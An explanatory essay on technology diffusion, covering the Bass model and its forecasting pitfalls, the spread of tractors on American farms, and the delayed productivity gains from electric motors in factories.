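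Sales at any moment are this chance multiplied by the number of households that have yet to buy:

S = m(p + qF)(1 − F)

If Y is the number that have already bought, so that Y = mF, the equation becomes

S = pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y²

As more households buy, each remaining one becomes more likely to buy, but fewer remain. Sales therefore rise, peak and fall, provided q is larger than p. If it is not, they fall from the first day. Solving the equation for time t since launch gives the adoption curve:

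F(t) = (1 − e^-(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p)e^-(p+q)t)

Setting p to zero turns this into a logistic curve with speed q, except that nobody would ever be first to buy. The peak follows from the sales equation:

- Time of peak sales: ln(q/p) / (p + q)
- Yearly sales at the peak: m(p + q)² / 4q
- Share of the ceiling reached by then: (q − p) / 2q

The last formula always gives less than half, so a Bass curve is steepest at a slightly lower level of adoption than a logistic curve is.

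Take a product with a ceiling of 20 million households, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. These are average values from past studies.

| Years since launch | Share of ceiling reached | Chance that a remaining household buys, yearly rate | Households yet to buy | Sales, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 20 million | 0.6 million |
| 3.6 | 20% | 10.6% | 16 million | 1.7 million |
| 6.2 | 46% | 20.5% | 10.8 million | 2.2 million |
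| 9.8 | 80% | 33.4% | 4 million | 1.3 million |

Sales peak after about 6.2 years, when 46% of the eventual buyers have bought. Over the whole curve, outside influence accounts for 21% of purchases and peer influence for the other 79%.

With the average values of p and q, adoption takes 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Doubling either one brings the peak forward by about two years, but doubling p shortens the climb only to 8.2 years, while doubling q shortens it to 5.2. If q does measure peer influence, as the model assumes, a manufacturer can bring the peak forward by advertising, but the length of the climb depends mostly on how strongly buyers influence each other.

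### The colour television forecast

Bass tested the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* [sic] (1969) on past sales of eleven consumer durables, and the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. This was an easier test than forecasting because the sales had already happened. The paper also forecast future sales of colour televisions.

In November 1966, Ward (1966) estimated in *The Color Television Industry* that American output would reach 4.5 to 4.7 million sets that year, about 80% more than in 1965, even though labour and tubes were scarce. Ward projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967 and thought they could rise further as smaller and cheaper sets appeared. Bass forecast that sales would peak in 1968 at a little under 7 million.

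The boom slowed sooner than the industry expected. Time reported in 1967 that estimates for the year had fallen by a million sets, probably mainly because of high prices. In September 1968 the trade magazine Mart (1968) expected that year's sales to reach 6 million. Bass had therefore put the peak somewhat too high, but he was right that the steep growth was about to end. Sales stalled for a couple of years, then rose well past the 1968 level in the early 1970s. The later rise is not a fair test of the model because it included replacements and second sets, which the model leaves out.

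Other researchers soon fitted the model to many more products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications from 15 articles, most of them to consumer durables. The average p was 0.03 and the average q was 0.38. Some applications used the same data, so there were fewer than 213 separate cases. Most of the products had probably succeeded, since a product that vanished after two years leaves little sales data to fit. Using these averages to forecast sales of a new product therefore assumes that people will want it.

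### Why early forecasts fail

A forecaster has to estimate p, q and m from sales to date. Bass did this by regressing yearly sales on Y (the number of past buyers) and Y². Plotted against Y, sales form an arch that returns to zero at the ceiling, m. Estimating m depends on the curvature of the arch, which comes from the Y² term. In the early years Y is small, so that term is tiny and the sales data lie close to a straight line.

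Two quite different products can therefore have almost the same sales for several years. The first column of sales below is for the product above, and the second is for a product with p = 0.0155, q = 0.325 and twice the ceiling.

| Sales during | Ceiling of 20 million | Ceiling of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 715,000 | 725,000 |
| Year 2 | 986,000 | 976,000 |
| Year 3 | 1,309,000 | 1,293,000 |
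| Year 4 | 1,653,000 | 1,676,000 |
| Year 10 | 1,442,000 | 3,527,000 |

In the first four years the columns differ by at most 1.5%, much less than the noise in real sales figures. By year 10 one product is in decline and sells less than half as much as the other, which peaked only a year earlier. A firm that used the wrong column after year 4 to decide how many factories to build would have far too many or far too few.

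Real data show the same problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Demand Forecasting*, a set of teaching slides, includes a product whose sales peaked in its eighth year. Ten years of sales figures give an estimated ceiling of 39.3 million units, but the first four years alone give 17.0 million.

The errors also have a pattern. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined why the estimated ceiling so often lands close to the number of people who have adopted by the last year of data. A forecaster who trusts such an estimate will almost always conclude that the market is nearly full. As more years of data come in, the estimated ceiling tends to rise and the estimated q to fall, so peer influence looks strongest in the shortest records. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the data are, how many data points there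 are and how far adoption still is from its ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the true curve leans to the left or the right, so no simple correction works for every product.

The estimates become stable once the data include both the take-off and the slowdown. The teaching notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* point out that these are the two events a forecaster wants to predict.

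One way round this is to set the ceiling and the other numbers before launch, using surveys and similar products. *DIRECTV*, a paper on the launch of an American satellite television service, describes a five-year forecast made in 1992. The forecasters surveyed potential customers about their intentions and took the rest of the numbers partly from comparable products, which they called "guessing by analogy". They judged the forecast quite good against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. That is encouraging, but they were assessing their own forecast, and firms have less reason to publish forecasts that failed.

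Before launch, a firm can also use the time a product took to reach the market to help forecast its adoption. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding the gap to the model made early forecasts significantly better. The link may exist because products that are hard to develop are also unfamiliar and hard to sell, in which case developing them faster would not speed up adoption.

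RCA's videodisc player shows how wrong an estimate of the adoption ceiling can be. The player, which played films from a disc but could not record, went on sale in 1981. Based on its market research, RCA expected 30% to 50% of American homes to have one within ten years. The company sold 100,000 players in 1981, half its target, and 500,000 in all by 1984. It withdrew the product in 1986 with a loss of $580 million. By the launch, a video recorder cost about the same, and the research had not taken video cassette rental into account. RCA's forecast did not come from the Bass model, but the model could not have predicted this either, because its ceiling, m, is a fixed number that takes no account of rivals.

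The size of a market may depend on the strength of peer influence rather than being fixed before people start to buy. The Bass model treats the two as separate numbers. *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias, 2012) simulates a population in which each person has a resistance to the new product, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A person adopts once the product's appeal, A, plus peer influence exceeds that resistance, where peer influence is J multiplied by the share who have already adopted. Those with a resistance below A adopt first, their adoption persuades a few more, and the process stops at a share of A/(1 − J). With A at 0.01, adoption stops at 2% if J is 0.5 and at 10% if J is 0.9. If J is 1, everybody adopts eventually. When 2% of the simulated people reacted against the majority, only half the population adopted instead of all of it. These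 are simulations, not data about any product, but they show how a small difference in peer influence could determine whether a product reaches a niche or nearly everyone.

### Whether q measures peer influence

As with the logistic curve, a good fit does not show that buyers influenced each other. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas at the same moment when a shower begins, all responding to the rain rather than copying each other.

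A rank model, in which buyers differ only in income or need, can imitate peer influence in the same way. Suppose a new television costs $700 and its price falls by $50 a year. The most each household would pay follows a bell curve, with an average of $400 and a standard deviation of $100. Each household buys as soon as the price falls to its limit, without knowing what any other household has done. After two years 2% have bought, after four years 16%, after six years 50%, after eight years 84%, and after ten years 98%. Fitting the Bass model to these figures would give a substantial q, even though no household influences another. Bemmaor showed in 1994 that a model in which people differ in how inclined they are to buy can produce exactly the same curve as the Bass model.

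Peer influence and price probably both affected how fast colour television spread. People could watch a neighbour's set, but the price clearly mattered. While the rest of the industry slumped in 1967, Philco-Ford offered a set for $299, and its first-half sales rose 65% from a year earlier. Motorola then cut the price of a 20-inch model from $429 to $329.

Peer influence can depend on how good the product is, because that affects what buyers tell each other. According to *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy used the model in 1980 to forecast the adoption of solar batteries, drawing on a survey of home builders. It concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for users to recommend, and postponed a wide launch until engineers could raise q by improving it.

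### The doctors and the new antibiotic

To separate peer influence from other causes of adoption, researchers need to know who influences whom. The best-known attempt is *Medical Innovation*, a 1966 book by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. They studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The researchers then searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed tetracycline. They concluded that the drug had spread through the doctors' contacts, and for decades textbooks cited the study as proof that diffusion is a social process.

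*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalysed the data and added the marketing, which the original study had left out. Lederle had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent its representatives to doctors everywhere. One of them recalled that the company had "swamped" physicians with the brand name. The original project had begun as a study of advertising for Pfizer, a rival company, and Coleman later said he had never seen the four cities.

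Van den Bulte and Lilien left marketing out of their first estimate of each doctor's monthly chance of adopting. The odds were two to three times as high for a doctor whose colleagues had all adopted as for one whose colleagues had not. They then added advertising, measured by pages in three medical magazines, with the effect of old pages fading by 25% a month. The effect of colleagues became statistically indistinguishable from zero in all four versions of the model, while Lederle's advertising had a clear effect. A model that included advertising but not colleagues' influence fitted about as well as one with both.

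The doctors' own accounts point mostly the same way:

| Source | Named as the first source of information | Named as the last source before adopting | Credited with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company representatives | 52% | 5% | 38% |
| Journal articles | 6% | 21% | 23% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 28% | 20% |

Drug company representatives told doctors about the drug and had the most influence overall. But colleagues were the most common last source before a doctor adopted it, much as among Iowa's corn farmers. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model does not separate hearing of a drug from judging it, so a strong effect of advertising on whether doctors had heard of the drug could hide a weaker effect of colleagues on how they judged it.

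Another weakness of the advertising measure is that it is the same for every doctor in a given month. It rose over the same months as the number of adopters, and its correlation with the measures of colleagues' influence was between 0.68 and 0.80. With 121 doctors in the analysis, the two causes are hard to tell apart, and anything else that grew over the period would look like advertising. Comparing doctors within the same month gives better evidence against peer influence. Earlier reanalyses had in effect done this, and found that doctors with more adopting colleagues were not significantly more likely to adopt than those with fewer.

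So the study does not prove that colleagues mattered, and it is too small to rule it out. Peer influence was also unlikely to show up with tetracycline, which belonged to a family of drugs that doctors already used, had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost patients the same. Doctors could see within days whether it had worked, so they had little reason to ask anyone. By the end of the 17 months of records, 105 of the 121 doctors had adopted it.

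*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) did find peer influence among doctors adopting another new drug, even after controlling for the company's sales effort. Van den Bulte had earlier been a leading critic of the tetracycline evidence. The strength of the effect depended on whether the doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and on how much of the drug their colleagues prescribed. The Bass model leaves out how much colleagues prescribe, because F counts only the number of adopters.

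### Moore's chasm

The Bass model also assumes that every buyer is equally persuasive to everyone who has not yet bought. Geoffrey Moore, an American consultant, rejected this in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), a guide to selling high-technology products to businesses. Moore argued that early adopters are visionaries, who put up with a new technology's faults for the chance of a big advantage. The early majority are pragmatists, who want a complete product that works and want to hear about it from people like themselves. Because pragmatists do not trust visionaries as a guide, sales can stall between the two groups, and many products fail in this gap, which Moore called the chasm.

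Moore advises firms to concentrate on one narrow group of mainstream customers, supply everything they need to make the product work, and use them as references for the next group. In the Bass model's terms, early buyers have very little peer influence on the mainstream, so a firm has to create a new set of early buyers within it. Supplying everything customers need also covers complementary changes, which visionaries are more willing than pragmatists to make themselves.

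Rogers, whose adopter categories Moore had borrowed, replied that past research did not support the idea of a chasm, since the categories divide a continuum.

Later research found a pattern that loosely resembles Moore's chasm. According to the teaching notes *Market Entry and Diffusion*, Golder and Tellis found in 2004 that sales of consumer durables typically fall by about 15% after their period of rapid growth and stay below the earlier peak for about five years. But this dip comes after rapid growth, when mainstream households have presumably begun to buy, whereas Moore's chasm comes before it. Golder and Tellis also studied consumer goods, while Moore wrote mainly about businesses. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2007) offered a possible mechanism by dividing the market into influential buyers, who keep up with new developments, and imitators, who copy those buyers. A dip can appear between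 the early and later parts of the resulting curve, and the two-group model performed better than the standard Bass model.

This evidence makes it plausible that sales of some products slow down between one kind of buyer and the next. It does not show that this happens to most products, or that the slowdown comes at Rogers's boundary, after the first 16% of adopters. Researchers mostly study products with a long sales record, so products that failed in a chasm would rarely appear in the data. A product that stalls at a tenth of its expected market may have reached Moore's chasm, or it may have already sold to nearly everyone who will ever buy it, and its sales up to that point would look the same in either case.

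## Tractors on American farms: price, credit and waiting for a better model

Iowa's farmers could try hybrid corn on a few acres before planting a whole crop of it, but a tractor cost hundreds of dollars and had to be bought whole. American farmers began to use petrol tractors in the 1900s, but in 1920 fewer than 4% of farms had one, and the share did not pass half until the early 1950s. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) gives the tractor as an example of a "diffusion deficit", the gap between the arrival of an innovation and its spread through its market. Economic historians disagree about whether there was a deficit. Some argue that many farmers would have gained from a tractor but lacked the cash or credit to buy one, while others argue that farmers bought tractors about as soon as they became profitable.

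### From horses to tractors

Horses and mules supplied nearly all the pulling power on American farms in 1910, and they ate the produce of about a fifth of the country's cropland. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, used census figures to trace how tractors replaced them:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
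| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 87.7% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 96.6% |

In the last row, the shares of farms are for 1959 and the share of power is for 1960. The 1920 figure for horses and mules is an extrapolation.

By 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the power on American farms, though fewer than a quarter of farms owned one. The two shares differed because large farms bought first and one tractor did the work of several horses. Counting owners also misses farmers who hired a tractor. In 1940 about a quarter of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and some of those farmers probably paid a contractor or neighbour to plough.

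Most farms that bought a tractor kept their horses for years. The first petrol tractors were huge machines that could plough but could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, appeared in 1917 with the same limitation. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops, and it could also drive the machinery it towed. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tyres on its new models in 1932, which made tractors much better at hauling. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse.

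Farmers cut their investment in horses long before they stopped using them. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year, except at the bottom of the Depression. Breeders cut back so sharply that the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Many farmers kept using the horses they already had, so the decline in the table is slow partly because those animals took years to grow old.

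### Which farms were big enough

Economists often explain who bought a tractor with a threshold model, which Paul David had used in the 1960s to study mechanical reapers. A farmer buys when

s × A > C

Here s is the yearly saving per acre from using a tractor instead of horses, after fuel and repairs, A is the number of acres, and C is the yearly cost of owning the machine. The threshold is the farm size at which the two sides are equal, C/s. One way to calculate C is as the level yearly payment that would pay off the price P, with interest at rate r, over the n years that the machine lasts:

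C = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^-n)

Suppose a tractor lasts ten years and saves $1.50 an acre each year, and a district has four farms of 60, 85, 100 and 160 acres.

| Price | Interest rate | Yearly cost | Threshold | Farms that buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | $136 | 91 acres | 100 and 160 acres |
| $1,000 | 4% | $123 | 82 acres | 85, 100 and 160 acres |
| $700 | 4% | $86 | 58 acres | all four |

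In this rank model, farms differ by size. The price cut lowers the farm size at which buying a tractor becomes worthwhile by 25 acres. The cheaper loan lowers it by only about 8 acres, because most of the yearly cost is repayment of the purchase price.

Manufacturers saw their market similarly. In 1937 Time's *Tractor Boom* described farms of 50 to 100 acres as the big undeveloped market, and an efficient, cheaper tractor as the way to reach it. Allis-Chalmers brought out a $495 model during the 1938 recession, when, as Time later reported, the rest of the industry was raising prices.

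The simple model assumes that a farm's acreage is fixed and that every user owns a machine. Early surveys contradict both assumptions. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had added land, an average of 120 acres each. In the Dakotas, 44% of adopters had added land. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some work for hire on other farms. The farmer with 60 acres in the example could make a $1,000 tractor pay at 6% by renting another 31 acres or by ploughing for neighbours. Olmstead and Rhode used state figures for 1920 to 1959 to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. A state with 10% more cropland per farm had about 8% higher odds of tractor ownership, and 10% higher odds of ownership led to about 2.4% more cropland per farm.

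Small errors in the estimated saving also change the threshold a lot, because most studies find that tractors and horses cost nearly the same to use. If the tractor in the example saves $1.25 an acre instead of $1.50, the threshold at 6% rises from 91 acres to 109.

### Cash, credit and the New Deal

Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, calculated threshold farm sizes for tractors in the Corn Belt, using Illinois and Iowa, and compared them with the sizes of actual farms. The comparison implied that nearly twice as many farmers should have invested in tractors in the 1920s as did. Ownership in the Corn Belt then rose from 25% to 40% of farmers during the Great Depression, when they might have been expected to spend less. Clarke argues that financial barriers held farmers back in the 1920s and that President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal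 programmes lowered those barriers after 1933.

A farmer with horses gets power largely by using land and labour to grow feed. A tractor owner needs cash for fuel and loan payments, whatever the crop sells for. To make a $136 payment, a farmer must sell 170 bushels of corn at 80 cents a bushel, but 425 bushels at 32 cents, the price in 1931 and 1932. In *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005) explain Clarke's argument that a farmer with a low income could sensibly keep horses to avoid the risk of running short of cash when crop prices fell, even if a tractor was cheaper on average.

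The length of the loan also matters. At 6%, payments on the $1,000 tractor are $136 a year for a ten-year loan and $545 a year for a two-year loan. A 160-acre farm saves $240 a year, so the tractor is a good investment, but with a two-year loan the farmer must find another $305 a year. The threshold model leaves out this problem because it spreads the cost over the life of the machine.

Farm loans became cheaper and longer after the 1920s, according to Clarke (1992) in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*. In the 1920s farmers paid about 6% interest, and only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years. The New Deal's Farm Credit Administration expanded public lending, and its land banks offered loans at 3.5% to 4% for 30 to 40 years. Private lenders cut their rates and lengthened their loans to compete. After the Second World War, half of farm mortgages ran for more than ten years.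 The Commodity Credit Corporation also lent farmers money against their crops, and the amount it lent per unit acted as a minimum price, which reduced the risk of a bad year.

The long loans were mostly mortgages on land, so they helped tractor buyers only indirectly, by leaving them more cash. Tractors were also easier to finance than horses in some ways. Tractor manufacturers lent money to their customers, and supporters of the horse complained that local banks accepted tractors as security but refused horses.

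### Better tractors and dearer labour

The opposing case is that tractor adoption was not delayed. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) modelled American farming with no credit barriers or thresholds, so that farmers could rent any amount of tractor, horse, land or labour and choose the most profitable mix. They used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, and measured tractor quality from the prices, sales and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955. The quality index more than doubled between 1919 and 1955, while the real price of the average tractor rose only modestly.

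The number of tractors in the model followed the real S-curve closely. Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model with one influence at a time fixed at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model had about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it had far too few in every decade, especially after 1940.

Wages matter because horses take more labour than tractors, both in the field and in the stable. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that in 1944 tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care compared with 1917–21. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, as did the share of farms with a tractor.

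Some of the model's success comes from its setup, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the figures for 1910 and 1960 and adjusted productivity so that farm output was right every year. The better evidence is the path of tractor numbers between those dates and the model's predictions for farm employment and land prices, which have correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 with the real figures. The model explains the national total without a shortage of credit, but it cannot be used to estimate how many farmers were unable to borrow, because everyone in it can rent a tractor.

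### Cheaper horses

Olmstead and Rhode agree that tractor design was crucial, but they add that tractors made horses cheaper to buy and feed. As northern farms and cities gave up horses, prices fell, and a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much in real terms as one in 1915. Farmers could also sell crops from land that had once fed horses, which lowered crop prices and therefore the cost of feed.

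This slowed the spread of tractors in places that had barely begun to use them. Although only 1.3% of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, the price of horses there had halved since 1920. Some of the cheap horses came from tractor sales. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part payment and shipped them south to reduce the supply at home.

Manuelli and Seshadri tested the effect of horse prices by holding them at their 1910 level, and the number of tractors hardly changed. The animal itself was a small part of the cost of using horses. But their test leaves out feed, which Olmstead and Rhode call the main expense, and it covers the whole country. Cheap horses may have delayed adoption in the South without much affecting the national total.

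Southern cotton farms had another reason to delay buying tractors. Fishback and colleagues summarise research by the economist Warren Whatley, who argued that landowners needed many workers to pick cotton by hand and kept them on the land as share tenants, who farmed a plot for part of the crop. A tractor would have reduced the work in spring, but the landowner would still have needed those workers in autumn. Lee Alston, another economist, thought the influence ran mainly the other way, with better tractors leading landowners to give up share tenancy by making hired workers easier to supervise.

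### Credit or a better machine?

The 1930s are the best decade for comparing these explanations. Low wages should have discouraged farmers from buying tractors, yet ownership grew. Clarke credits the New Deal, partly because the threshold seemed to change little between 1930 and 1940. The economic historian William White objected that Clarke lacked evidence of how much tractors had improved. A better tractor saves more per acre, so the threshold may have fallen a lot.

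The timing fits both accounts. According to the magazine Farm Collector, yearly tractor sales fell from 250,000 in 1929 to 19,000 in 1932, then rose by 80% in 1933 and by 40% in 1934. The recovery began at the same time as the New Deal and just after rubber tyres came on sale. General-purpose tractors rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940.

The order in which farmers adopted tractors supports the view that the machine's limitations delayed adoption. Gross (2017), in *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, points out that early tractors suited wheat but could not do all the work that corn required, such as weeding between rows. Tractors spread first in the Wheat Belt and reached the Corn Belt on a large scale in the 1930s. Many of the Corn Belt farmers whom Clarke counted as late may have had no suitable tractor to buy. This explanation is weaker for the end of the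 1920s, when the Farmall had been on sale for five years, though its main plant made only about 24,000 a year.

In Olmstead and Rhode's state figures, larger farms account for about 8% of the rise in the log-odds of tractor ownership between 1920 and 1960, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22%. Most of the rest is a general upward trend in all states. Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of that trend to better design, but a nationwide improvement in credit would produce the same trend, so the figures can't separate the two explanations.

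Fishback and colleagues ran a more direct test in their 2005 conference draft, comparing New Deal spending with the growth in tractors across about 3,000 counties. A simple comparison shows no clear link between farm loans and tractors, but this could be misleading because the government may have lent most where farms were in the worst trouble. They therefore looked for differences in lending that were unrelated to the demand for tractors, using factors such as a county's latitude and longitude and its congressman's committee seats. With this method, each extra dollar of loans per farm resident raised the growth in tractors over the decade by about 0.5%. The effect is large, since loans often differed by $76 or more between counties, but it depends heavily on the method. Latitude affects crops and growing seasons as well as lending, and controlling for soil, weather and state may not fully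 remove that influence. In *The Newest on the New Deal*, Fishback (2018) says more cautiously that payments to farmers for reducing their crops appear to have been associated with the spread of machinery.

Better machines probably explain most of the growth in tractor use between 1920 and 1940, and higher wages probably contributed to further growth after that. Limited credit probably kept some Corn Belt farmers from buying tractors in the 1920s, but the threshold calculations are too unreliable to show that it stopped half of those who should have bought one.

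### When it pays to wait

A farmer with enough cash and land could still have a good reason not to buy a tractor. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that buyers consider how a technology is likely to improve. An early buyer may own an outdated machine a few years later, so waiting for the next version can be sensible. Rapid improvement can therefore slow adoption, and buyers who seem behind the times may have made a good forecast.

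Suppose that the farmer with 160 acres will retire in ten years, and that a tractor bought now or next year will last until then and have no resale value at that point. Today's model costs $1,000 and saves $240 a year. Ignoring interest, buying now gains the farmer 10 × $240 − $1,000, or $1,400. If next year's model costs the same but saves $280 a year, waiting gains 9 × $280 − $1,000, or $1,520, so the farmer should wait. If it saves only $255, waiting gains $1,295, and the farmer should buy now. The two choices give the same gain when next year's model saves about $267 a year, or 11% more than today's. Including interest at 6% hardly changes that figure.

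A farmer who expects a price cut gains by waiting a year if the cut is larger than a year's savings from the tractor. In January 1922 Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395. At savings of $1.50 an acre, a farmer with fewer than about 150 acres did better to buy after the cut than a year before it. A farmer with 300 acres would have given up $450 of savings to get the tractor for $230 less. Large farms give up more savings by waiting, which is another reason for them to buy first.

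Buyers around 1920 had good reason to expect better tractors. Roy Bainer, who used early tractors and later became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without improved air filters the machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a tractor lost about 14% of its value each year in 1920 and about 8% in 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri include a version of Rosenberg's argument in their model, where a tractor's yearly rent has to cover the value it will lose when better ones come out. But they do not measure how much of the delay this caused, and the census does not distinguish farmers who were waiting for a better tractor from those who could not get a loan.

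Waiting for another price cut like Ford's would have been a mistake. Falling farm incomes and the price war drove about two-thirds of tractor manufacturers out of business between 1921 and 1924. By 1929 International Harvester sold 60% of wheeled tractors and Deere another 21%. The remaining firms hardly changed their prices during the slump of 1929 to 1933, while most other prices fell, so tractors became more expensive in real terms when farmers had less to spend.

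## Electric motors in factories: why benefits came decades after the invention

Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor was almost as easy as putting a new tractor to work, but it saved very little money by itself. The large gains came once manufacturers had also changed their machines, buildings and ways of working. American factories began to use electric motors in about 1883, but their output per hour of work did not start to rise quickly until about 1919.

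Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this delay famous. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Economists at the time could not understand why productivity, the amount a country produces from given amounts of labour and equipment, was growing so slowly despite a wave of inventions in electronics and communications. David compared this with the situation in 1900, when the light bulb was about twenty years old, yet only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, as Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts.

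### A factory built around a steam engine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories drove their machines before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal rods, called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from there down to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above, and fire could spread through the same holes.

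Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting, and machine operators had to fill the oilers every day and tighten the belts as they stretched.

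### From one motor to a motor on every machine

Manufacturers first used a large electric motor to turn the old shafts. This helped small firms because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, includes an estimate that an engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower burned as little as 1.5 pounds. Five horsepower of electricity cost about as much per day as the wages of the man who tended a small engine. Large factories gained mainly if they could bring in cheap power from a distant river. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Factories had to change almost nothing else at this stage, and the shafts and belts stayed where they were.

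In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. A manager could stop one department without stopping the others, and a breakdown affected only one group. Machines that did related work could stand together, and some firms paid less for fire insurance because they no longer needed holes in the floors. But firms had to rearrange their factories to get these benefits, and some put up new buildings. An 1897 bicycle factory in Connecticut, for example, had workshops in six wings, which would have been hard to run from one central shaft.

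Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. The saving came to less than 1% of total cost, so it was a weak reason to buy motors.

The last stage, called unit drive, put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether. It cost more to install because it required more motor capacity. Ten machines that each need up to 3 horsepower, but rarely all at once, might share a 5-horsepower motor. If each has its own motor, they need 30 horsepower in total. Devine reports that unit drive commonly required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

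With a motor on each machine, known as unit drive, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had been, and lamps and skylights could light the whole floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineers' meetings, so they probably describe the best cases. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that unit drive allowed single-storey factories, where materials could flow in a line. These buildings were cheaper because their walls did not have to support heavy shafts.

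Unit drive needed complementary changes that took decades:

- **Machines.** Toolmakers had designed their products for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted 30% of their models to take a motor, and a textbook of 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend.
- **Motors.** Alternating-current motors, which went on sale in 1892, were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current type, but they ran at a fixed speed. They became more useful as factories bought specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.
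- **Cheap power.** In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities, which had large steam turbines and long-distance lines. David and Wright report that the price of this power fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. They credit new state regulation as well as engineering, because it freed utilities from town governments and let them serve whole regions.
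- **Skills.** Simply installing motors did not guarantee a gain. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and sent engineers to plan their use for free. In the 1920s employers also looked for workers who could learn a series of new routines, and often took a high-school education as a sign of this.

Many firms were slow to give each machine its own motor. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended running groups of machines from a shared motor for some uses, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with a motor until 1962.

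### When productivity rose

The table combines the figures in Devine's two accounts. The second column shows electric motors' share of the horsepower installed to drive factory machines. The other two give output per hour of work and output per unit of capital (buildings, equipment and stocks), with the 1899 level set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
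|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

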